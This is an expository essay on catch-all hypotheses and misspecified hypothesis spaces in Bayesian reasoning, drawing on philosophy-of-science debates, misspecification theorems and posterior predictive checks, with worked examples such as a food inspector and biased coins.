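# Catch-all hypotheses and the growth of hypothesis spaces in ideal reasoning agents

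## What goes wrong when the true hypothesis is missing

In Bayesian theories of reasoning, an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set, called its hypothesis space, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. The true hypothesis may not be in the set. Scientists have often divided their confidence among a few theories when the right one was something nobody had yet thought of, and an agent that reasons flawlessly from a fixed list can end up in the same position. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed two main remedies. One is a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is true exactly when none of the agent's explicit hypotheses (the ones it has formulated) is true. The other is a set of rules for adding hypotheses to the space. How far these remedies can work, even for an ideal reasoner with no lapses of logic or memory, is a question for philosophy of science, probability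 theory and the theory of rational agents.

### Hypotheses and conditioning

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a probability distribution over possible evidence. For anything the agent might observe, call it E, the hypothesis H fixes a number P(E | H), the *likelihood*, which is how probable E is if H is true. "The coin is fair" gives any particular run of ten tosses a likelihood of 1/1,024. The agent also starts with a *prior* P(H), its probability for the hypothesis before the evidence. Bayes' theorem then yields the *posterior*, the probability after it:

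P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator P(E) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. An agent that adopts the posterior as its new probability is *conditioning* on the evidence. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to think in odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and checks each for *Salmonella* with a test strip, which she takes to be perfectly reliable. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the hygiene rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive.

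The likelihood of that result is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for an unclean one. If she began with equal priors, her posterior for "clean" is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, and she is almost certain that the kitchen is unclean. But even an unclean kitchen would produce five positives out of five only about once in 3,000 visits. Conditioning takes no account of this, because her odds depend only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 3.2 million to one.

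### Probability zero

The inspector's priors on "clean" and "unclean" add up to 1, so, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, any hypothesis she never listed has in effect a prior of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so evidence from more dishes cannot raise that probability above zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed what he called *Cromwell's rule*, which says that only logically false statements should get a prior of 0 and only logically true ones a prior of 1. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese would have to keep it at zero even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

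The rule is hard to obey in full. A prior can put positive probability on at most countably many hypotheses, but even the possible biases of a single coin form a continuum. For coins, the agent can instead spread a smooth density over all the biases, so that every interval gets some probability though no single point does, and its forecasts will still converge on the right bias. This method doesn't work for every possible pattern in an endless stream of observations. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, take it as established that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. The line of argument for this goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

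An agent's physical size is another obstacle. In their survey *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that an agent which is part of the world it reasons about is smaller than that world, and so cannot store even one fully detailed model of it. Other agents make the problem harder, because learning what they will do requires some prior probability on their actual policies, and those policies may depend on predictions about the agent itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, construct a broad class of policies that contains the best responses to the policies in it. Researchers had previously known only small classes with this property.

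### A grain of truth

If the true hypothesis has some prior probability, however little, then with true probability 1 the agent's forecasts *merge with the truth*, meaning that the largest gap between its probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. This follows from the central theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive.

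An agent meets the theorem's condition if it has a *grain of truth*, meaning that it puts a positive share of its prior on the true hypothesis. Its overall forecast is then a × (true distribution) + (1 − a) × (something else), with a greater than zero. The size of a affects how long the merging takes, but not whether it happens. Sterkenburg and de Heide stress that this is a very strong kind of convergence, since it covers events in the infinite future that nobody could ever check. They settle for a weaker kind that concerns only the next observation.

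Merging concerns forecasts and does not guarantee that the agent identifies the true hypothesis, because two hypotheses may differ about the past and agree about everything still to come. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want to use such results to bound the risk from an AI system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they show that the posterior of the true hypothesis goes to 1 when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the hypotheses are all distinct. They also prove that, even without independence, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if its prior is 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that misleading evidence will ever push its posterior below 0.05%.

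### When every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call it *misspecification* when no hypothesis in the agent's space is true. The agent still conditions as before and its posteriors still add up to 1, so it assigns all of its probability to false hypotheses.

It tends to go to the hypotheses that are least far from the truth, in a particular sense of "far". The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a hypothesis q from the true distribution p is

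D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. This measure matters because of how conditioning works. Each observation adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the agent's log odds between two hypotheses, and over a long run the average addition approaches the difference between their two divergences. Even a small difference, added up over thousands of observations, produces overwhelming odds.

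Suppose the inspector's kitchen actually infects 10% of its dishes. The "unclean" hypothesis diverges from this true rate by about 0.037, and the "clean" hypothesis by about 0.144. So after a thousand dishes she would be almost certain of "unclean", and she would forever expect twice as many infected dishes as she finds.

Berk (1966) proved the classic theorem in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses. If the hypothesis space is finite, these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to far richer hypothesis spaces.

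The conditions matter, though. Conditioning usually finds the best available approximation when the list of hypotheses is short, but it can fail when the list is long. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which the outcome averaged zero for every input, but the amount of noise depended on the input. About half the points sat exactly at zero and the rest scattered around it. Their Bayesian agent considered curves of increasing complexity, each with the same amount of noise everywhere, so all its hypotheses were false. The closest was a flat line, and the prior gave the simplest models substantial weight. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen restricted the agent to a single model of high but finite complexity, it eventually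 recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed.

### Two false coins

Berk also noted that several hypotheses may be equally close to the truth, and that the posterior may then never settle down, even in a case as simple as tossing a coin.

The coin is fair. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4, and gives them equal priors. Each has the same divergence from the truth, ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.144. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and every tail divides them by three, so the log odds after any number of tosses are

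(heads − tails) × ln 3.

With a fair coin, heads minus tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one at each toss with equal chance. After 10,000 tosses its standard deviation is 100, and in about half of all runs one side leads by more than 67. A lead of that size means odds of more than 10³² to one. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% only if the lead is four or less, which happens in about 4% of runs. So the agent is typically nearly certain of one false hypothesis, and chance determines which one.

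When the true hypothesis is missing, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and an agent with only two hypotheses, that the coin has bias p or that it has bias 1 − p. They show that, with probability 1, the posterior of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. This happens because the log of the posterior odds follows a symmetric random walk, which crosses zero infinitely often and reaches ever greater highs and lows. The agent never stops switching between the two hypotheses, though the waits between switches can be enormous.

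More data makes this worse. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate the same effect for biases of 0.4 and 0.6, where each toss is weaker evidence. The posterior is still between 1% and 99% in 27% of runs after 1,000 tosses, in about 9% after 10,000, and in under 1% after a million.

An exact tie between two false hypotheses is unlikely in practice. Usually one is a little closer to the truth and will eventually win, but this can take a very long time. When Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 by 0.42, that hypothesis becomes the closer one. After 1,000 tosses, the agent still gives more than 99% to the *worse* hypothesis in 14.8% of runs, and the chance of this stays above 1% until there have been more than 11,000 tosses. They suspect that something similar happens in biology, where Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often report probabilities close to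 100% for trees that contradict one another. Their explanation is a conjecture, but the contradictory results are real, and at most one tree in each conflict can be right.

In the coin case, the agent's forecast for heads before the first toss was the average of 1/4 and 3/4, which is 1/2 and exactly right. Conditioning on the tosses made the forecast worse. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior at each step, by a fraction that shrinks over time at a suitable rate. Its forecasts converge to the best *mixture* of its hypotheses, so in this case they would return to 1/2. This helps only if some mixture is close to the truth. If the two hypotheses were 0.6 and 0.8, every mixture would give heads a probability of at least 0.6, which is too high for a fair coin.

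Conditioning keeps one guarantee even without a grain of truth. A forecaster's score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian agent's score never exceeds that of any hypothesis h in its space by more than ln(1/prior of h). For the two coins, this margin is ln 2, about 0.7, however many tosses there are. But the guarantee covers only hypotheses in the agent's space. Over 10,000 tosses, someone who said "one half" every time would score roughly 1,400 lower than the agent.

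### Hypotheses, concepts and computing time

An agent can lack the true hypothesis for different reasons. The simplest is that the agent left it off the list, as the inspector did with the kitchen that infects 10% of its dishes. She has every concept she needs to state the correct hypothesis, and she can write down its likelihoods as soon as someone mentions it.

An inspector in Cromwell's day would have been worse off. She had no concept of bacteria, so she could not have considered whether to include "each dish has a 10% chance of carrying *Salmonella*" in her list of hypotheses. New concepts can also disrupt an agent's values as well as its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss "ontological crises", in which the things an agent values turn out not to appear in its better model of the world.

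An agent may also have the right hypothesis but too little computing time to work out exactly what it predicts. It might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the world, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood, which this agent cannot calculate. The standard theory ignores this difficulty by assuming that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. But an agent can accept axioms that determine whether a given large number is prime without knowing whether it is. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that starts from a computable prior and conditions on each theorem as it proves it therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and its beliefs can swing back and forth much as they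 do with the two coins.

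## How probable is "none of the above"?

An agent that adds a catch-all hypothesis must give it a prior and a likelihood before applying Bayes' theorem. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about both numbers since at least 1959.

### From Savage to Earman

At a meeting in London that July, the statistician George Barnard challenged Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records their exchange. Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of possibilities is complete, and that no list of hypotheses ever is, because someone with more imagination may later think of a new explanation. Savage replied that the list can "always be completed by tacking on a catch-all 'something else'". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would usually be very vague, but he thought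 that "something else" was itself usually very improbable.

Barnard asked what the probability of heads is for a penny, given the hypothesis "something else". Dennis Lindley, who also took part, thought nobody had to answer. He said that a posterior is conditional on there being nothing new, and that he could set aside a small probability ε for hypotheses no one had suggested. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to 1.

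Savage sided with Lindley and gave the example of measuring the melting point of californium. The element might turn from solid to gas without melting, or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' theorem still gives a distribution for the melting point, assuming there is one, without needing numbers for the other possibilities. Barnard objected that two probabilities of one third, each conditional on a different list of alternatives, need not mean the same thing. And if a scientist only wants to compare two listed hypotheses, the likelihoods already show how far the data favour one over the other. He said that all probability is supposed to add is the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe".

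The philosopher Abner Shimony gave the catch-all a larger role in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. He called his view "tempered personalism". Personalists take probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief, and Shimony tempered this by adding a condition. As he restated it in *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, every seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough that it could be accepted by the end of the investigation. The catch-all extends the same openness to hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony suggested giving it no numerical prior. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, read him as allowing it a fairly high one, because science has proved difficult and frustrating. The two readings are compatible, since someone can think a proposition quite probable without having a number for it. On Salmon's reading, Shimony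 disagreed with Savage, who had expected the catch-all to be very improbable.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman described the catch-all as a well from which new theories draw their prior probabilities. But he doubted that this could work for a long series of new theories or for a scientific revolution.

### One unknown likelihood

The difficulty about the likelihood shows up in a small calculation. Suppose an agent gives H1 a prior of 0.6, H2 a prior of 0.3 and the catch-all the remaining 0.1. It then observes some evidence E, which has a probability of 0.01 if H1 is true and 0.001 if H2 is true. Write x for the unknown probability of E given the catch-all. Then

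P(H1 | E) = 0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × x) = 0.006 / (0.0063 + 0.1x)

| x | H1 | H2 | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.822 | 0.041 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.941 |

The posterior probability of H1 falls below one half when x exceeds 0.057. So an agent that can't tell whether x is nearer to 0.001 or to 0.1 can't tell whether H1 is almost certain or probably false. More evidence may not help. If a second observation has the same three likelihoods as the first, the posterior probability of H1 can be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.995, depending on x.

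Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, called the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable". The catch-all is equivalent to a long "or" statement that joins all the hypotheses not on the list, including those that nobody has conceived. Its likelihood is therefore an average of theirs:

P(E | catch-all) = Σ P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ | catch-all)

The sum runs over hypotheses that the agent can't name, with weights it doesn't know. Some of these hypotheses may predict E with certainty, but this doesn't determine the average. Salmon argued that estimating the average would require guessing the future history of science.

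His companion paper, *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), has an example from astronomy. The Ptolemaic system, with the Earth at the centre, gives zero probability to the full set of phases of Venus that Galileo observed. The Copernican system predicts the phases, but it also implies that the stars should seem to shift during the year, and no astronomer of the time could detect a shift. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, makes both observations certain. For an astronomer who had never heard of it, Tycho's system would have been part of the catch-all, along with countless others that predicted something else.

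The value of x is constrained because the catch-all's likelihoods for all the possible results of an experiment must add up to 1. If there are a thousand possible results, the likelihoods average 0.001, and an agent that fixes them before it sees the result can give a value near 1 to only one. This makes the last row of the table a rare case, but it doesn't answer Salmon, because the agent still has no way to know which results the unknown theories make probable.

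Salmon's solution was to leave the catch-all out of the comparison and look only at the odds between explicit theories, on which x has no effect:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = (0.6 / 0.3) × (0.01 / 0.001) = 20

The ratio is 20 in every row of the table. Salmon acknowledged that the method only compares theories and never evaluates one by itself. One of his own examples shows how serious this limitation can be. In the 1830s David Brewster was still defending the theory that light consists of particles against the theory that it is a wave. He had discovered that a gas can block light of one precise colour while letting through almost identical colours, and neither theory could explain this. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong by then. A ratio between the two theories cannot show that both have become less credible.

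### A catch-all too small to matter

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show that it isn't safe to ignore "something else", even if Savage was right that it is usually very improbable.

They imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. According to theory A, every ball is labelled "A" except one, which is labelled "Z". Theories B to Y are the same, with their own letters in place of "A". According to theory Z, every ball is labelled "Z". Repeated tosses of a fair coin decided which theory is true, so A has a prior of about 1/2, B of about 1/4, and so on down to Z with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is a "Z".

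This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under each of the first 25 theories and of 1 under theory Z, so the posterior of A falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, but this one follows from its own numbers.) Suppose that someone simplifies the problem by dropping theories X, Y and Z, whose priors add up to only about one in ten million. All the remaining theories make the draw equally improbable, so this person's probability for A stays at 1/2. The omission matters because Bayes' theorem depends on ratios. It lowers the probability of drawing a "Z" if A is false by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but this makes that probability some thirty million times too small.

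Their other example starts from a probability of 0.999999 that the Earth is roughly a sphere and rests on nothing. If every photograph from space showed a tetrahedron, that probability should fall to about 0.001. Someone who had left out the tetrahedron theory, which has a prior of 10⁻⁷, would still put it at 0.99999.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an agent may ignore very improbable theories if at least one of the theories it considers makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if none of the ignored theories does. The first condition would hold in the earlier calculation if E had a probability of 1 under H1 and 0.1 under H2. The ratio of H1's posterior to H2's would still be 20, but H1's posterior would lie between 0.82 and 0.95 whatever the value of x.

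The food inspector is in the opposite position. Under the better of her hypotheses, the probability that all five dishes would be infected was one in 3,000. If she had given a catch-all a prior probability of just 0.001, and the catch-all made that result certain, its posterior probability would have been 86%. Fitelson and Thomason suspect that scientists have often been in her position, but they offer no historical cases, so how often this happens is an open question.

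### De Canson's reply

Many philosophers have concluded that Bayesians should not use catch-alls, or at least should not give them ordinary probabilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) breaks their argument into three premises and disputes all three. The first is that catch-alls are unintelligible, because the agent can't spell out their content. The second is that there is no principled way to give an unintelligible proposition a probability. The third is that a theory of reasoning must not rely on propositions that have no principled probability.

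She mainly objects to the inference that someone who doesn't know what a proposition says can't judge how probable it is. She imagines someone who has received a wrapped book and has only ever heard of two kinds of book, novels and poetry collections. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many admired theories have failed can be confident that today's theories will fail too, without knowing what will replace them. In both cases the agent knows something useful about the catch-all without knowing its content.

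De Canson also doubts that "unintelligible" picks out catch-alls in particular. If a proposition is intelligible only when the agent can list its instances, then "the book is a novel" is unintelligible too, since nobody can list all novels. If the agent need only recognise the proposition as true when shown an instance, then the catch-all is intelligible, since the recipient would recognise a book that was neither a novel nor poetry. And a layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "something else" understands the first two no better than the third.

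Banning propositions that are hard to assess would rule out far more than catch-alls. For example, the recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems. How hard a proposition is to assess is a matter of degree, and a strict ban would exclude many of the scientific hypotheses that Bayesians most want to study.

This is a good defence of giving the catch-all a prior, but it does much less to defend the likelihood, which was what Salmon objected to. He called "the likelihood on the catchall" utterly intractable, and de Canson quotes the sentence with "[probability of]" in place of "likelihood on". She does discuss likelihoods, and argues that what an agent knows about a catch-all can be enough to relate it to the evidence. In the book example it is, because a love of experimental writing makes an unusual present more likely. But a pessimist in Brewster's time might have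 been 90% sure that both theories of light were false, and still have had no idea how probable a dark line at one exact colour was under theories yet to come. In this case, a well-founded prior does not narrow the range of possible posteriors for H1 at all. If the catch-all's prior in the earlier calculation rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with H1 still twice as probable as H2, H1's posterior can be anything from 0.0007 to 0.95.

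Romanovskiy (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis that surveys this debate. He finds that a prior for the catch-all is very hard to assign in general, though not demonstrably impossible, and that the likelihood is even harder to assign and at least sometimes intractable.

De Canson is still right that explicit hypotheses can have the same problem. Salmon himself says that before Newton there was no reasonable way to judge how probable it was under the Copernican system that the stars would show no visible shift, because nobody knew how far away they were. But the Copernicans could add the assumption that the stars are enormously distant and then debate how plausible that was. No one can do this for a catch-all, because adding specific assumptions turns it into an explicit hypothesis.

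### An interval instead of a number

De Canson suggests in passing that *imprecise probabilities* are worth considering. An agent with imprecise probabilities has a set of probability functions instead of one, so the probability it assigns to a proposition may be an interval. Suppose that the catch-all's prior lies between 0.05 and 0.2, that x lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and that H1 is initially twice as probable as H2 on every function in the set. After the evidence, the probability of H1 lies between 0.21 and 0.95. An interval this wide is not much help to someone who has to act on H1, but it accurately represents what the agent knows, and H1 is now 20 times as probable as H2 on every function in the set.

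The agent can't avoid the problem by making the interval as wide as possible. Romanovskiy proposes to treat the catch-all's prior as a variable that can take any value between 0 and 1. If x is greater than zero, the posterior of H1 then ranges from almost 0 to 0.95. The lower end stays near 0 however many later observations favour H1, because for any amount of evidence there are priors close enough to 1 to outweigh it. The agent could therefore never become confident that its list contained the truth unless it had evidence for some upper limit below 1 on the catch-all's prior.

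### The record of past science

Salmon thought of priors as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. On this view, the catch-all's prior would estimate how often scientists' lists of serious candidates have lacked the truth. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argues that this has happened repeatedly. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each failed to conceive of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists took seriously. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have such *unconceived alternatives* too.

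This record is hard to turn into a probability. One difficulty is deciding which episodes to count, since the study of heredity in Darwin's day had far fewer researchers and much cruder instruments than genetics has now. Another is deciding what counts as success. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, so if only the exact truth counts, it was missing from every list of theories of motion that physicists drew up before the twentieth century, and the catch-all should have had a prior near 1. If a very good approximation also counts, the prior should have been much lower.

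Bas van Fraassen argues in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), without relying on the historical record, that scientists who choose the best available explanation may be choosing the best of a "bad lot". To believe that explanation, they must also think it more likely than not that the truth is among the explanations they considered, and comparing those explanations can't show this. In the calculation above, for example, H1 beats H2 by 20 to 1 even in the row where H1's probability is below 6%.

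Darrell Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* puts the same challenge in terms of Bayes' theorem. Evidence e can make a theory h highly probable only if the product P(not-h) × P(e | not-h) is low. Requiring P(not-h) to be low from the start would be wrong, because experiments sometimes establish theories that people had doubted. The wave theory, for example, made the surprising prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. So P(e | not-h) has to be low, and a scientist's estimate of it may jump as soon as someone thinks of a serious rival that also predicts e.

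Rowbottom then extends the argument from theories to observations. He imagines archaeologists who find ancient murals that seem to show ducks and build a theory on them. Later someone digs up the remains of an extinct animal, the rabbit, and the pictures can be seen equally well as rabbits. The archaeologists had recorded seeing pictures of ducks, but that observation depended on which animals they knew about.

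Models can be missing too. For more than a century after Newton, physicists didn't know how much his mechanics could predict, because they hadn't yet worked out the models and reformulations they needed for complicated systems. Even the ratio Salmon wanted to rely on could therefore be wrong. H2's likelihood of 0.001 may be far too low because nobody has yet found the model with which H2 predicts E.

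Still, Rowbottom asks scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are approximately true, why they are confident that no unconceived alternative would substantially change their estimates. If they have no good answer, their confidence is unjustified, but it doesn't follow that the catch-all is probable.

### When nobody finds an alternative

Sometimes scientists search hard for a rival to a theory and find none. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove that under certain assumptions this failure is evidence for the theory. String theory is their leading example, since it has no direct experimental support and its defenders often cite the lack of alternatives.

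The proof works through a quantity that nobody observes, the number of alternatives that fit the existing data and meet the field's other requirements. It makes five assumptions:

- Given the number of alternatives, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the scientific problem is.
- Failure does not become more likely when there are more alternatives, or less likely when the problem is harder.
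- The theory does not become more likely to be right when there are more alternatives.
- The agent gives positive probability to at least two different numbers of alternatives, and the larger number makes both the failure and the theory strictly less likely. This excludes an agent who is already certain that there are infinitely many.

The theory is therefore more probable after the failed search than before it. The theorem doesn't determine how much more probable. The main objection concerns the size of this increase, since the search may have failed only because the problem was too hard for the people working on it.

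Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the theory has no rivals and a 70% chance that it has several. If the theory is right with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, its prior is 0.41. If the problem is easy, so that scientists would miss existing rivals only 10% of the time, a failed search raises the theory's probability to 0.77. If the problem is hard and they would miss them 95% of the time, it rises only to 0.42. An agent that initially thinks the problem equally likely to be easy or hard ends up at 0.51 after a failed search, and raises its probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.72.

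So a failed search is strong evidence only if there is independent reason to think the searchers would have found an alternative if one existed, for instance because they have quickly found rivals to similar theories before. The argument also requires a prior over the number of alternatives. Someone persuaded by Stanford will put most of that prior on large numbers, so a failed search will do little to change their mind.

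### How people judge "all other problems"

In practice, people often set a catch-all's prior using only their sense of how complete the list looks. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this sense in *Fault Trees* (1978) by showing students a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a breakdown into branches. The tree covered reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

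The group that saw the full tree put 7.8% under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given a combined 39%. If the second group had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, raising the battery's from 26% to 43%. A third group, whose tree lacked the other three named branches, put 22.7% under "all other problems", where the first group's answers implied 61.1%. Professional mechanics did somewhat better but made the same mistake. They put 21.5% there, where other mechanics' answers implied 44.1%.

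Hirt and Castellan (1988) objected that the branches are vague. Someone who doesn't see a branch for the ignition may reasonably count some ignition faults as battery faults, and to that extent the shift is not an error. This probably doesn't explain the whole shift, because vandalism and a faulty starter don't fit easily under the remaining branches.

If people judge scientific theories in the same way, we should be somewhat suspicious of Savage's impression that "something else" is usually very improbable. But the students and mechanics presumably knew that ignitions fail, so the experiment measured how far people overlook causes they already know about. No one can run the same comparison for theories that nobody has conceived, because no one can draw the full tree.

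## Noticing that the current hypotheses fail

The food inspector couldn't tell from her posterior that five infected dishes were a very surprising result under both of her hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn expect that very low likelihoods on every explicit hypothesis will usually prompt scientists to look for a new one, but their model doesn't include the decision to do so. A low likelihood isn't enough reason by itself, though. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and nobody should doubt that the coin is fair for that reason. The agent needs something to compare the likelihood with. It can use simulated data, a stand-in for the missing hypotheses, or the winnings of someone who bets against its forecasts.

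### Simulating data from the fitted model

A *posterior predictive check* compares the real data with data that the agent's own hypotheses would typically produce. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces it to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984. It has four steps:

1. Condition on the data y to get a posterior.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as y.
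3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose a summary T, such as the number of infected dishes, and count how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one.

The result is a *posterior predictive p-value*, P(T(simulated) ≥ T(y) | y). In the inspector's case, nearly every hypothesis drawn from the posterior is "unclean", and only about 3 in 10,000 simulated visits produce five infected dishes.

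The check also exposes the two false hypotheses about the coin, that its bias toward heads is 1/4 or 3/4. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads 5,034 times in 10,000 tosses. The agent becomes almost certain that the bias is 3/4, but its simulations produce about 7,500 heads, with a standard deviation of about 43. The real count is 57 standard deviations lower.

Whether a check reveals a problem depends on the choice of summary. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, an agent that considers every fixed bias will find nothing wrong with the number of heads in 100 tosses. But it will expect about 50 switches between heads and tails, and the actual sequence has 99. An agent that checks only the number of heads will miss this. Some statisticians also object that these checks detect too little, because the agent tests its hypotheses on the same data it used to fit them.

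Researchers disagree about how much a failed check helps them find a better hypothesis. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) says that a small p-value often suggests how to generalise the model, for instance by replacing a symmetric distribution with a skewed one. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that a failure may leave the modeller with little guidance. How much a failure helps probably depends on the summary being checked. A count of switches points fairly directly to a pattern in the order of the tosses, whereas the inspector learns only that there are too many positives, which could mean that the kitchen is filthier than she thought possible or that her test strips are contaminated.

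### Whether checking is part of Bayesian reasoning

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating and that good statisticians do it anyway. An agent that learns only by conditioning is certain that some hypothesis in its space is exactly true. Scientists rarely believe this, and Gelman and Shalizi have never seen a social science model that came close. So a scientist has to check the agent's work from outside. Gelman and Shalizi cite Fitelson and Thomason's work as a reason to doubt that a catch-all hypothesis would fix the problem.

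Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States is an example of finding a model's failure by checking it against data. The first model gave each state its own baseline but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between how rich and poor people voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

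In another study, Gelman and a colleague used a standard model in which redrawing electoral districts shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph contradicted this model, and in the model that replaced it, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party. In both cases the researchers rejected a model before they had an alternative. Physicists were in a similar position around 1900, when they had good reason to think that Newtonian physics had serious problems but did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

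Some Bayesians reply that anyone willing to consider further models should have included them in the hypothesis space from the start. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. Kruschke (2013) gives a more moderate reply in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*. He agrees that a posterior shows only which of the available options are "less bad", and that this makes checks important. But he thinks the check should lead to a larger model, which the statistician then fits and assesses by Bayesian methods, without relying on a p-value to decide.

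Kruschke is right that we can use Bayes' theorem once we have a larger model, but conditioning on the old hypothesis space can't prompt the statistician to build one. Gelman and Shalizi's preferred method, looking at graphs, leaves the decision to build one to human judgement. An ideal agent without a statistician supervising it would need its own rule for choosing summaries of the data and deciding which mismatches with the model matter.

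### A catch-all with a stand-in likelihood

Another approach keeps everything within Bayes' theorem by giving the catch-all an invented likelihood. Suppose the inspector gives it a prior of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between "clean" and "unclean". If the catch-all treats each test as a fair coin toss, five positives have a likelihood of 1/32, and its posterior is

0.01 × (1/32) / [0.01 × (1/32) + 0.495 × 0.00032 + 0.495 × 10⁻¹⁰] ≈ 0.66

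She could instead average over all infection rates from 0 to 1, weighting them equally. The likelihood is then the integral of r⁵, which is 1/6, and the posterior is about 0.91. Either way, a hypothesis that started at 1% is now the most probable, which is a fairly clear sign that the original list of hypotheses was poor.

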